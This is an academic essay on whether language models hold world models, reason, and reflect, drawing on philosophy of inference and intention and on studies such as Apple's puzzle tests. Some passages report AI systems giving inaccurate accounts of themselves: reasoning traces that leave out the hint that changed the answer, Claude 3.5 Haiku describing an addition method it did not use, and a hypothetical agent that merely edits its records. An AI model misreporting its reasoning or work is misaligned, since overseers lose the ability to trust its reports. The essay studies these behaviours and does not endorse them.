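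People who can explain a rhyme scheme can almost always spot a missing rhyme, but in a language model the two abilities may depend on different mechanisms. A model that explains the scheme but misses the error resembles Aristotle's beginner, except that it can plan a rhyme successfully on another occasion. Its failure to spot the error therefore doesn't show that it has no representation of rhyme. Beckmann and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Lepori and colleagues, which found that language models can form a representation from their input and still fail to use it when a task requires it.

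### What would change minds

Beckmann and colleagues propose asking which parts of its environment a network represents, and when it uses them, instead of whether it has a world model. This approach fits the evidence better than either of the original views. The taxi network represented the streets but sometimes lost its position, and the orbit network represented the paths but apparently not the force. Language models are probably just as uneven, given the "motley mix" of mechanisms that Beckmann and Queloz describe.

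None of this would persuade Searle, who could deny that even a perfect map means anything to the network. But experiments could refute the narrower claim that a language model's states track only words. They could also refute the opposite claim, that good prediction requires a model of the world that produced the text.

In one such experiment, researchers would find the state in which a current language model represents the tilt of the Moon's orbit and set it to zero, without mentioning the change in the prompt. If the model then predicted a lunar eclipse at every full moon and a solar eclipse at every new moon, and corrected a calendar that left them out, it would be very hard to maintain that the state tracked only words. If it answered zero when asked about the tilt but predicted eclipses as before, the defenders would have to explain why a system that describes orbits so well doesn't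 use that information to predict eclipses.

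## Does step-by-step output count as reasoning?

A language model could represent many facts without being able to draw conclusions from them, just as a taxi network with an accurate map still has to use the map to choose a turn. Reasoning models write paragraphs of argument before they answer, which looks like drawing conclusions. Whether this is reasoning depends on what reasoning requires, and philosophers' standards range from one that excludes every existing machine to one that a small shorebird might meet.

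Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, gives a short argument that is useful for comparing these standards:

1. All sparrows fly.
2. Abe is a sparrow.
3. Therefore, Abe flies.

Any current chatbot can supply the last line when given the other two. The standards differ on how it must produce that line to count as reasoning.

### Seeing that the conclusion follows

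The philosopher Paul Boghossian's *What is inference?* (2012) is about reasoning that a person consciously performs, even if quickly, rather than the automatic processing by which people judge distances. For example, someone remembers that it rained last night, concludes that the streets are wet, and picks her shoes accordingly. Under his *taking condition*, a thinker must take her premises to support her conclusion and draw the conclusion for that reason, so it isn't enough for the conclusion to come to mind after the premises.

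Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, defends the taking condition with the example of a gloomy man who, whenever he thinks "I am having so much fun", goes on to think that there is so much suffering in the world. The first thought, because of its content, causes the second. But the man isn't inferring anything, since he doesn't treat his fun as a reason to believe in the suffering. Boghossian thinks that without the taking condition we couldn't distinguish inference from this kind of association.

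The main objection is that the condition leads to a regress, which Lewis Carroll described in 1895. Suppose that taking the premises to support the conclusion means believing "If all sparrows fly and Abe is a sparrow, then Abe flies". That belief looks like another premise. The thinker now has to take all three premises to support the conclusion, which adds a fourth, and so on, so she never reaches the conclusion. A second regress arises if she has to infer that her premises support her conclusion, because she would then have to take the premises of that inference to support its conclusion too.

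Boghossian answers that people have a vivid impression that the premises of a simple argument support its conclusion, without inferring it. Aquinas similarly thought the intellect grasps first principles without proof. On Carroll's regress, Boghossian compares the thinker to a tennis player who intends to play a backhand if the ball comes to her left and a forehand if it comes to her right. This general intention guides each stroke without any reasoning about that stroke.

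The tennis example stops the regress, but it also weakens the case for the condition. If a general state can take a player from ball to stroke without an inference, it is unclear why a similar state couldn't take a thinker from premises to conclusion without a separate act of taking. Wright (2012) concludes that philosophers should drop the condition. *Inference Without the Taking Condition* defends the similar view that a person can infer something without representing that her premises support it. These critics still need another way to exclude the gloomy man.

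Boghossian excludes machines for a separate reason. He says we hold people responsible for reasoning well or badly, whereas with a machine we hold at most its designers, builders or users responsible. He excludes animals too, because he doubts that they could have reasoned otherwise. His account makes reasoning depend on responsibility, so we can't use it to decide whether a machine reasons before asking whether it is responsible. Boghossian acknowledges that he stipulated this notion of reasoning because it matters for judging how rational a person is, and he allows that a looser notion may fit what we are tempted to call inference in animals and machines.

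### Rules that ignore the subject

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, propose a standard that doesn't require awareness. They define a *bare inferential transition* as a move from one thought to another that meets three conditions. The thoughts must have parts that combine as words do in a sentence. A logical rule in the system's basic workings must produce the move because of how those parts fit together. Nothing else may intervene to cause the move. In the sparrow example, the rule would be that if all Fs are G and something is an F, then it is G.

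They argue that people often reason this way without noticing. In one experiment they cite, people read a sentence of the form "If p then q" for two and a half seconds. Then *p* appeared for a twentieth of a second, too briefly to be seen consciously, and this made *q* easier to process. Flashing *q* instead did not make *p* easier to process. This result fits a logical rule, because *q* doesn't imply *p*, whereas a mere association should have worked in both directions.

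Association also responds to evidence differently from inference. Someone who learns that bananas are red will stop inferring that a banana is yellow. But if she only associates two thoughts, good evidence that they are unrelated won't break the link. It will break only after she has had each thought many times without the other.

Shea draws a related distinction between two kinds of computation. A *content-specific* step works only because of what its inputs and outputs are about, as when a network has learned to label a certain pattern of pixels "train". A *non-content-specific* step follows a procedure that works whatever the subject is. A language model could complete the sparrow argument in the first way, because "sparrow" and "fly" often occur together in text. It would then output "Abe flies" even without the first premise. To tell the two apart, we could change that premise to "All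 sparrows do long division" and see whether the model outputs "Abe does long division".

Neural networks can learn steps of the second kind. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment in which Wu and colleagues trained a transformer to find the value of a variable in short programs with lines like "a = 7", "b = a" and "c = b". Early in training, the network relied on shallow tricks tied to particular content. Later it developed a general mechanism that followed the chain from line to line, whatever the names and values were. The researchers confirmed this by intervening on the network's internal states.

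It is less clear that such a mechanism fully meets Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's standard. A language model's states are long lists of numbers, and Millière and Buckner regard it as an open question whether those states have sentence-like parts. But the standard does allow for mistakes, because a rule can belong to a system's basic workings even if other processes interfere with it most of the time. When a model's learned associations about apples and institutions override the syllogism circuit, this could therefore be a case of reasoning with interference. Any failure could be explained this way, so the explanation is acceptable only if researchers can find both the rule and the interference inside the network, as they did in that case.

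### Inference without language

Cameron Buckner has proposed a lower bound for inference that is low enough to include animals. A comparison that Boghossian takes from the philosopher Hilary Kornblith illustrates the issue. A frog will suck up a lead pellet that rolls past it as if it were a fly, and will keep doing so when more pellets follow. A nesting piping plover lures predators away by pretending to have a broken wing, but if a particular animal turns out to be harmless, the plover stops performing for it. Kornblith thinks the bird is reasoning, because it combines what it perceives now with what it learned before.

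On Buckner's view, as he and Millière summarise it, an animal can reason by judging how similar a new case is to familiar ones, provided the features it compares are a good guide in its environment. For example, it might expect an unfamiliar bird to fly if the bird is built like others that fly, but not if it is built like a penguin. Reasoning, on this view, doesn't require sentence-like thoughts or strictly logical rules. A language model would count as reasoning if it moved from one internal state to the next using general procedures that respond to the structure of a problem, rather than just activating memorised pairs of inputs and outputs.

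This standard may be too low, since an image classifier also generalises to photographs it has never processed, and few people would call that reasoning. *Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems* accommodates such cases by treating inference as a continuum, from merely causal transitions at the bottom to conscious reasoning in words at the top. A classifier would then be near the bottom and the plover somewhat higher, and the question would be how far up a language model belongs.

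### Apple's puzzles

The best-known evidence that reasoning models don't really reason comes from Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave the models four kinds of puzzle that the researchers could make larger without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs this takes at least

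$$2^n - 1$$

moves, so three discs need 7 moves and ten need 1,023. In the other puzzles, the models had to swap two rows of checkers, ferry people across a river, and rearrange stacks of blocks.

The researchers compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode. They collected 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size, allowed up to 64,000 tokens per answer, and used a simulator to check the moves. On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, the accuracy of both fell to zero. As the puzzles approached the size at which their accuracy reached zero, the reasoning models began to write shorter traces, although they had plenty of tokens left.

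Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed a general problem-solving ability. Their most troubling finding is that giving the models an explicit algorithm did not improve their performance, even though the models then only had to follow a method rather than discover one.

Lawsen (2025) replied the same month in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that Lawsen says the model Claude Opus mostly wrote. The reply identifies one clear mistake. The river puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three, yet the researchers scored the models as failing it, so those scores of zero don't measure reasoning. Lawsen also says that the models were penalised for correctly recognising that the puzzles were impossible, but quotes no answer in which a model did so.

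Lawsen's argument about output limits is weaker. At about ten tokens per move, a solution for twelve discs takes roughly 41,000 tokens and one for thirteen takes 82,000, which is over the limit. But as Lawsen admits, most of the models failed before nine discs, when they were still far below the limit. Lawsen suggests that they cut their answers short, and quotes an answer that broke off with a remark that the pattern continues. That may explain some of the failures, and it fits the shorter traces.

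Small slips probably explain some of the others. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, its chance of completing ten discs without an error is

$$0.999^{1023} \approx 0.36$$

A person who made one mistake in every thousand moves would do no better, unless she noticed the illegal move and went back to fix it. Shojaee and colleagues found that the models often didn't go back. When the models failed, they tended to settle on a wrong answer early and use the rest of their tokens on it.

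Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with fifteen discs. The models nearly always succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for firm conclusions. They could therefore specify the solution without listing all 32,767 moves. But the program is a standard textbook exercise, so the models may have reproduced it from their training data. A better test would add an unfamiliar rule that makes the textbook program produce illegal moves.

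The Apple study is good evidence that the models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out a long procedure in text. It is much weaker evidence that they did not reason at all, because a system that goes wrong after a hundred moves may still have worked out the first ninety. The study also doesn't show how well an agent would do if it could write and run a program to carry out the procedure.

### Small changes to familiar problems

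Shorter problems can be more revealing, because their length can't explain a model's errors. Millière and Buckner describe tests that trivially change a well-known problem. In one children's riddle, the question is whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. If the metal is changed to half a kilogram, the feathers are heavier. A model that answers "they weigh the same" has probably matched the question to the original riddle. On Shea's distinction, its answer would then have come from a content-specific step.

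Models have failed many tests like this, including the one with the transparent popcorn bag. Millière and Buckner (2026) say that models that solve advanced mathematics can still fail variations on trick questions. But the tests they cite date from 2023 and 2024 and mostly used models that did not write long reasoning traces, so their failure rates can't be assumed to hold for current models. Experimenters need to write new variations for each test, because the published ones may now be in the training data.

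People also make mistakes when the subject of an argument distracts them from its form. Psychologists call these *content effects*. Consider the argument that all birds have feathers, sparrows have feathers, and therefore sparrows are birds. It is invalid, since the same form would prove that a feather duster is a bird, but people often accept it because they already believe the conclusion.

The Wason selection task shows the effect even more clearly. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and people must say which ones to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, but most people overlook the 7. In another version with the same logical form, the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18, and each of the four cards shows what a person is drinking or how old they are. Most people correctly check the beer drinker and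 the 16-year-old.

According to Millière and Buckner, Lampinen and colleagues found in 2024 that language models make mistakes similar to people's on syllogisms and Wason's task. The models were also less confident about the problems that take people longer. If these errors don't show that people can't reason, they don't show that models can't either. But this argument covers only errors that people also make, so it doesn't apply when a model outputs that half a kilogram weighs the same as a kilogram.

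Content doesn't always override logic in people, though. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite a study in which people read arguments and judged either whether the conclusion followed or whether it was believable. When the two conflicted, as in a valid argument with the conclusion that a feather is heavy, people were slower and less accurate at judging believability, but the conflict barely affected their judgements of logic. It was as though they had registered the logical form automatically. An experimenter could run the same comparison on a language model, using its accuracy and confidence in place of reaction times.

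### Mathematics

The strongest evidence that models reason comes from mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from the institute Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the original problems. In September 2026, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that the problems are now too easy to show which of the best models is better.

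High scores on older tests can be misleading. Shojaee and colleagues noticed that models did worse on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on the 2024 edition, although human contestants did better in 2025. The most likely explanation is that the training data included some of the 2024 problems. Memorisation is a less plausible explanation for correct answers to original research problems, such as those in FrontierMath. But on FrontierMath a computer checks only the final answer, so a model can score without a sound argument.

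Proofs are harder to get right by accident. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The Next Web reported that OpenAI says the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. Mathematicians have probably not examined most of those results yet, so they remain unverified claims.

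A machine-checked proof settles that the theorem is true as written in Lean, and people then only have to check that the Lean statement means what its author intended. It doesn't settle how the model found the proof. Suppose a model has one chance in 10,000 of producing a correct proof, and a program keeps asking until the checker accepts one. After 50,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is

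$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{50{,}000} \approx 99.3\%$$

A proof accepted by the proof checker Lean would be as good as any other, even if it was found largely by guessing. Lean checks only the argument, which Boghossian distinguishes, as a set of statements, from an inference, which is a movement of thought.

But the guessing can't be blind. A program that typed random symbols would not produce a substantial proof in the lifetime of the universe, so a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts must be very good at picking promising steps. Hobbes might have called this skill prudence. Mathematicians also try ideas that fail, and nobody denies that they reason. It would help to know how many attempts lay behind each of OpenAI's manuscripts, and whether the model recognised the successful ones before Lean verified them.

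### What the written steps do

A long trace can give a transformer the extra computation a problem requires. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a fixed number of rounds of computation before it produces each token. Some problems need more. For example, five cups might each cover a different coin, with a list of a thousand swaps to make in order. Each swap acts on the arrangement left by the last. If a widely accepted conjecture in computer science is right, no fixed number of layers could track where all the coins end up without a trace, once the list is long enough.

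Writing out the steps removes this limit. If the model writes down the arrangement after each swap, the next step only has to read the latest arrangement and exchange two cups. The text serves as memory, like the digits a person writes down during long multiplication. The Apple results suggest that this matters in practice. On the medium puzzles, reasoning models beat ordinary ones even when both had the same token limit and the ordinary models could use their tokens for many separate attempts.

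A trace can help a model reach the right answer without showing the model's reasoning. Kaya Stechly, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues tested this in 2025 by training small transformers to find paths through mazes. Each training example included a record of how a standard search algorithm had found the path. The networks often produced a correct path after an invalid record of the search. Other networks, trained on records from different mazes, did about as well, and in some cases better. Millière and Buckner take such results as evidence that the validity of a trace can have surprisingly little to do with whether the answer is correct.

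Those networks can't have used the trace to search the maze they were solving, because it described a search of another maze. The trace may have helped in some other way, perhaps by giving the network extra rounds of computation. But these were small networks trained on a single task. A model that solves the cup problem by writing needs to know the current arrangement at each step, and it may be reading it from the trace. To check, we could change one arrangement halfway down the trace. If the model continued from the altered arrangement and reached the answer that follows from it, the written steps would be part of how it solved the problem.

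### Reasons the trace leaves out

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' reasoning traces mention what changed their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. When a model switched to the answer in the hint, they checked whether its trace mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces did so 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. In most cases, the trace contained an argument for the answer but didn't mention the hint.

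These traces are *unfaithful*, meaning that they misrepresent what produced the answer. The model may still have reasoned. Relying on a professor's opinion can be sensible, and a model that did so may have made a good inference without writing it down. Models can also get from one fact to another without a trace, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it went from Dallas to Texas to Austin. But the argument in an unfaithful trace, even if valid, is not the model's reason for its answer. Anyone who wants to know whether the model reasoned has to look at its internal states.

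People also give reasons that had little to do with what they did. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers strongly favoured the one on the far right. When asked why, they talked about the quality of the stockings, and nobody mentioned the position. We conclude that these shoppers were wrong about why they chose as they did, not that they never reason.

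The comparison only partly supports the models. The shoppers explained a choice they had already made, while a trace comes before the answer and can affect it. People also often change their minds when someone refutes their stated reasons, which shows that they relied on those reasons. If a model kept its answer after someone had refuted every step in its trace, we would have good grounds to think the answer did not depend on the trace, and no grounds yet to think the model had better, unstated reasons.

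### How the three standards apply

By Boghossian's standard, current models don't reason. They can write that the premises about sparrows support the conclusion, but the work on hints shows that what a model writes may not be what led to its answer. Researchers could look for an internal state that registers that a conclusion follows. If removing that state stopped the model from concluding that Abe flies, while it still represented both premises, the model would have something like taking the premises to support the conclusion. Boghossian would still deny that it reasoned unless it also had the kind of control that makes people responsible for their reasoning, and no experiment on syllogisms could show that it had such control.

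It is not yet clear whether language models reason by Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's standard. Networks can learn rules that ignore the subject matter, and at least one language model has such a rule for syllogisms, though other mechanisms often override it. Evidence is still missing on whether the model's states have sentence-like parts. Researchers could test this by replacing only the part of a state that stands for "fly" in the first premise with the part for "swim", and checking whether the model's conclusion became "Abe swims". If this worked for arbitrary words and several forms of argument, it would be hard to deny that the model makes bare inferential transitions, but the model would be associating if it worked only for familiar combinations.

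Buckner's standard is the easiest to meet, and the best current models very probably meet it in mathematics. They solve original problems at a level that stored answers can't explain, and experiments on smaller networks show that training can produce the general procedures that the standard requires. This conclusion would be in doubt if the problems were in the training data, or if the successes depended on an enormous number of attempts. It also applies only to the kinds of tasks for which there is such evidence, since a model could reason its way through a research problem and still answer a question about feathers from memory.

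## Is reflection more than prediction about oneself?

"I am going to be sick" is usually a forecast, while "I am going to take a walk" usually states an intention. In *Intention*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) asked what the difference is, since both sentences are about the speaker's future and either can turn out false. Her question matters here because reflection, or thinking about one's own beliefs, motives and actions, might be only prediction about oneself. In that case, a system trained to predict could learn to reflect as it learns anything else. Otherwise, a system could forecast its own behaviour perfectly without ever deciding what to believe or do.

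### Forecasts and intentions

A speaker can use the same sentence to predict what she will do or to express an intention. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* uses the example "I am going to fail this exam". An unprepared student would mean this as a prediction, but a student who wants to annoy her parents could be announcing a plan. Anscombe thought the difference lay in how the speaker would justify the sentence. The unprepared student would cite evidence, such as her marks, and the other would give a reason to fail. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* describes the test as whether the question "Why?", when it asks for a reason for acting, applies to what the speaker says she will do.

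Forecasts and intentions also go wrong in different ways. Anscombe imagines a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and lists everything he buys. If butter is on the man's list and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he bought, and he can't correct it by changing the list. If the detective wrote "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's list.

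During pretraining, a language model is in the detective's position. When its prediction and the text disagree, the training program adjusts the model, not the text. But the same model may later run as an agent and write "I will now run the tests", a sentence it learned partly from programmers who were stating an intention. To find out whether the sentence is more like the shopper's list or the detective's, we would have to see whether the agent, on discovering that the tests never ran, runs them or just corrects its report.

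Asking the agent "Why?" would tell us less, because a chatbot can produce a reason for almost anything. Anscombe raises a similar doubt about people. She describes a man who pumps water into a house, knows it will poison the people inside, and says he is only doing his job. She asks whether he can settle what he intends just by saying so.

### Looking at the reasons

In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), the philosopher Richard Moran distinguished two ways of finding out about one's own mind. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, illustrate them with two questions about the weather. If someone asks whether you believed yesterday that it would rain today, you search your memory. If they ask whether you believe it is raining now, you consider the weather rather than yourself. Moran calls this second way *transparency*. It applies to action too. If friends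 ask whether you will take a job, you normally think about the job rather than how often you have accepted jobs before.

*Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) describes a friend who has come into some money. He agrees that there are better uses for it than gambling, but he predicts that he will gamble it away and adds that anyone who knows him would say the same. The paper calls this a kind of bad faith, because he treats his conduct as something to speculate about when it is his to decide.

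The friend's mistake is to let his forecast take the place of a decision. The forecast may still be correct, and he would be foolish to ignore it. If he has gambled away every windfall so far, he could use the prediction to decide what to do today, such as asking his sister to look after the money. Liu and Price report that the philosopher Frank Ramsey allowed for this in 1929. Ramsey thought a person could ask "Shall I be able to keep it up?" about a future action, but only by treating her future self as somebody else.

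A language model could answer questions about itself by working out what AI assistants usually do. A similar method, commonly used to improve answers, is to have the model answer the same question many times and keep the most frequent answer. Keshet objects that a model that picks an explanation this way doesn't endorse it as its own conclusion. He is right about this method, because it counts answers without examining the reasons for them. But his objection doesn't apply to a model that reads its candidate answers and rejects the most frequent one because it contains an invalid step.

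### Betting on one's own choice

Some philosophers think that a person deciding what to do cannot also predict what she will do. Isaac Levi's slogan for this thesis is "deliberation crowds out prediction". In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) defends a weak version, that someone choosing among several options should regard each as a serious possibility. This is plausible because she has nothing to decide about an option she is certain she won't take.

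Levi and Wolfgang Spohn also hold a much stronger version. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, illustrates it with a diner choosing between red and white wine. On this view, while she deliberates, she can't rationally assign any probability to ordering the red, not even one half. Her friends can, and she could too this morning, before she began deliberating.

The best-known argument for the strong version is about betting. On a traditional account, a person's degree of belief is the price she considers fair for a bet. If she would pay up to 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, she thinks rain is 70% likely. Now suppose that red wine is worth $3 to the diner and white wine $2, after she has paid for them. Someone offers her a ticket that pays $10 if she orders white. If she buys it for *c* dollars and orders white, she ends up with 2 + 10 − *c*. Without the ticket she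 would order red and end up with 3. She should therefore buy it whenever

$$2 + 10 - c > 3, \quad \text{that is,} \quad c < 9$$

She would pay up to $9 for a $10 ticket on white, as if she were 90% sure of ordering it. If the ticket paid $100, she would pay up to $99, as if she were 99% sure. For a $10 ticket on red, which she prefers, she would pay up to $10. Her prices for the two $10 tickets would imply a 90% chance of white and a 100% chance of red, which is impossible. These prices depend on how much she prefers red and on the size of the prize, and give no information about what she expects to order. Liu and Price show that this holds generally in Ramsey's theory, which defines degrees of belief by such choices. In that theory, a bet on your own present act only adds a reward to the act.

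The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz replied that this shows only that bets are a poor measure of belief when the bet affects the outcome. Hájek gives the example of falling asleep. He is normally almost certain that he will fall asleep tonight, but if a million dollars depended on it, he would probably still be awake at five in the morning. It doesn't follow that he has no expectation about sleep on an ordinary night. The reply succeeds, because a person can hold a belief even if betting on it would change it.

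Hájek also points out that the strong version has odd consequences. Suppose he is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and is sure his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't assign a probability to choosing Iraq, he can't assign one to her worrying either, although her worrying is not what he is deciding. And if someone is torn between two job offers and one university raises its salary by $10,000, it is natural for her to think she has become more likely to accept that offer, even though she is still undecided.

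Levi also argues that if a rational person is certain that she will choose rationally, and assigns probabilities to her options, she must assign the bad ones zero probability. They then stop being serious possibilities, so her principles of choice have nothing left to exclude. Hájek answers that she can be certain that she will choose rationally before she has worked out which option is best. She may also have good reason to doubt that she will choose rationally.

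### What may change the probability

In the 1990s the philosopher Brian Skyrms described deliberation as itself a process of revising probabilities. As Hájek explains, an undecided person starts with a probability for each option, works out how good the options are, and raises the probability of those that are better than her present mixture. In a simple version of such a rule, the diner's probability *p* of ordering red becomes

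$$p' = p \times \frac{3}{3p + 2(1-p)}$$

If her probability starts at 50%, it rises to 60% after one round and 69% after two. After ten rounds it is about 98%, and she has practically decided.

If this is right, the same numbers can serve as predictions and as steps in making a decision. But the probability of red increases because red is better, not because the diner has learned anything about her habits. James Joyce, who rejects Levi's thesis, still holds that a person may legitimately ignore any evidence about what she is likely to do while she is deliberating. Liu and Price conclude that Joyce and Levi disagree mostly about words, since Joyce treats what Ramsey would call an intention as a kind of belief. Whether it is called a belief or an intention, a deliberator revises it for different reasons than a forecaster revises a prediction.

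If a language model gives refusal a probability of 0.7, that number helps determine what it writes, but it isn't an opinion about what it will write. A coin has an even chance of landing heads without expecting anything. There is also no accepted way to find out what a model expects. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Keeling and Street that each of the usual methods is unreliable. A model's stated confidence depends partly on random sampling, the consistency of its answers depends on the temperature setting, and the probabilities it outputs are for tokens rather than claims. Experimenters can still test whether good reasons affect a model's behaviour more than information about its past behaviour does, and this is more useful for thinking about language models than the fact that they compute probabilities.

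Whether a prediction is about oneself depends on what counts as the agent. Liu and Price imagine a man whose phone assistant constantly estimates what he will do next. The man and the phone together have probabilities for his present choice, even if he has none. Similarly, developers sometimes add a separate program that estimates whether an AI agent is about to do something harmful. The program's estimate isn't the agent's own reflection, just as the phone's estimate isn't the man's. But the agent or the man could take the estimate into account when deciding.

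### Wanting to want

In 1971 Harry Frankfurt argued that persons are distinguished by their ability to care about which of their desires move them. An unwilling addict wants a drug but also wants to stay clean, and he wants the second desire to determine what he does. Frankfurt called this a *second-order volition*, and he called someone without any such volitions a *wanton*. A wanton addict may also have conflicting desires, but he doesn't care which one he acts on. Both addicts might correctly predict that they will take the drug, so predicting one's own behaviour doesn't amount to reflection of this kind.

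Critics asked why a second-order volition should have special authority. The addict might also wish that he cared less about staying clean, and if each desire needs a higher one to endorse it, the series never ends. Frankfurt answered that a person can end the series by committing himself decisively to one desire. Gary Watson objected that if a commitment can do this, it is unclear why the person had to go beyond his original desires.

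Watson's point matters for machines because a programmer could easily add a level, by writing one program that ranks another's goals and deletes the lowest. Few people would say the pair cared about anything. Fleig-Goldstein makes a similar point, following Akeel Bilgrami. Someone who doesn't yet scroll compulsively through social media may be disposed to acquire that habit, but this doesn't mean she thinks she ought to. Adding further dispositions about dispositions wouldn't turn them into a commitment.

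Christine Korsgaard bases her account of reflection on reasons rather than on Frankfurt's higher desires. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she argues that a person can step back from a desire and ask whether it gives her a reason to act. The desire gives her a reason only if she can endorse it on reflection. She tests it against her conception of herself, for example as a parent or a citizen, and ultimately against her identity as a human being. G. A. Cohen objected that a member of the Mafia could endorse a murder in the same way. Korsgaard accepted that the Mafioso would be under a kind of obligation, but thought that further reflection would lead him to give up his identity as a Mafioso. Even if she is wrong about where his reflection would lead, her account explains how a motive can be someone's own without being a good one.

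Developers already train some models to criticise and revise their own answers according to a written list of principles. Fleig-Goldstein compares this to an internal conscience. Such a model applies the principles to what it has written, but the method doesn't require it to consider whether they are good ones. To meet Korsgaard's requirement, it would also have to be able to assess the principles, and its assessment would have to affect what it did.

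### The self as one more thing to predict

David Velleman's *Practical Reflection* (1989) makes the best case that intention is a kind of prediction. He holds that an intention is a belief about what one will do, which differs from other beliefs about the future because having it helps to make it true. Someone who says she is going to take a walk needs no prior evidence, because saying so helps to bring the walk about, whereas predicting that she will be sick doesn't help to make her sick. On this view, self-knowledge comes from a model of oneself, which differs from a model of the weather only in its subject and its influence on conduct.

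Language models seem to meet this standard easily. When a model writes "I will answer in French", that sentence becomes part of its input and makes French words more probable. But a prediction can fulfil itself without being an intention. An insomniac who thinks "I won't sleep tonight" may lie awake because of that thought, although she doesn't intend to. If someone asked her why she won't sleep, she would cite evidence, such as how badly she slept last night.

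Velleman can answer that someone who intends to do something accepts the prediction that she will do it because she wants to do it and knows that accepting the prediction will help. This excludes the insomniac, but it also makes the person's reasons part of the intention, so intentions differ from forecasts in more than their subject and effects. His view is still a plausible account of what reflection is made from. A system could reflect by making predictions about itself, if it revised them for good reasons and changed its conduct when it fell short of them.

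Philosophers also disagree about where to look for an intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates theories that treat intention as a mental state explaining action from those that don't. Philosophers who hold the first kind of theory would want to search a network's internal states, while Anscombe's followers would pay more attention to how an agent's actions fit together over time.

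### Keeping to a plan

Suppose an AI agent that does a company's billing writes in its records on Monday, "I will send the client a corrected invoice on Friday." Experimenters could delete the sentence from some copies of the records and see whether the agent still sends the invoice. If deleting it makes no difference, the sentence was at most a forecast. If the agent sends the invoice only when the sentence is there, the sentence affected what the agent did, but so did the sentence about French.

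They could then give the agent new information. If it learns that the client has cancelled the order, it should drop its plan to send the invoice. Telling it that it has missed three of its last ten deadlines would be more revealing. A good forecaster would lower its estimate of success to about 70%. An agent that meant to send the invoice might also lower its estimate, but it would set a reminder too.

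Finally, the experimenters could make the mail server fail on Friday. Like Anscombe's detective, the agent might only correct its records to show that it sent nothing. Or it might treat the unsent invoice as a mistake to fix, send it on Monday and explain the delay. An apology alone would be weak evidence of the second response because, as Fleig-Goldstein observes, chatbots often use "You're right", "That's a great new point" and "I apologize for my earlier error" interchangeably, although only the last is appropriate when someone has broken an undertaking.

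An agent might do all this because it has learned from text how conscientious clerks behave. That wouldn't disqualify it, since clerks also learn from other clerks. But it is a good reason to test the agent with obstacles that clerks don't normally meet, such as another program that keeps changing the agent's records.

### Adapting to changed limits

Fleig-Goldstein's *meta-reflective capacity* offers one way to test this. It is the ability to keep doing as well as one's limits allow when someone changes those limits. For example, a chess program might use a rule of thumb that works well for looking five moves ahead. If a faster computer lets it look fifty moves ahead, it needs to switch to a better method, but most programs would keep using the old one.

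A change in circumstances tests commitment to a goal only if it makes the goal harder or easier to achieve. A vegan who moves from Portland to Berlin hasn't passed such a test if both cities have plenty of vegan restaurants. Experimenters can make a language model's task harder by putting misleading information in the prompt. GPT-3 would correctly answer that 3 + 3 is 6, but when told that the answer was 7, it might apologise and agree. GPT-4 still answered 6. Fleig-Goldstein considers this a sign of a real but limited commitment to rational norms.

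That seems too generous a reading of one sum. GPT-4 may have had a stronger association between "3 + 3" and "6", and a model that rejected every correction would also pass. A fairer test would mix true and false corrections and check whether the model accepted only the true ones. Fleig-Goldstein describes the opposite failure in image generators. When asked for a room with no elephant, some drew an elephant, apologised when the user complained, and drew another.

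His test works better on a harder case. Two vegans would both eat meat if they were starving on a desert island, but one would think she was doing wrong, while the other would think survival was a legitimate exception. To tell them apart, Fleig-Goldstein suggests strengthening their self-control, perhaps by training or with a drug. The first might then refuse the meat, but the second would still eat it, because nothing had been stopping her from following her principle. The test is close to Frankfurt's contrast between addicts and doesn't rely on what anyone says.

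But the capacity doesn't require reflection in the ordinary sense. Fleig-Goldstein holds that a laptop exercises this capacity when it switches to a low-battery mode, but the laptop doesn't consider whether it has good reasons to save power. Showing that a system can assess its goals would require other evidence.

### What models can report about themselves

A system needs some access to its own motives to assess them. In their 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers asked the model how it had added 36 and 59. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Its training data would have contained this schoolbook method many times, but the network had actually combined an estimate of the sum with a calculation of the last digit.

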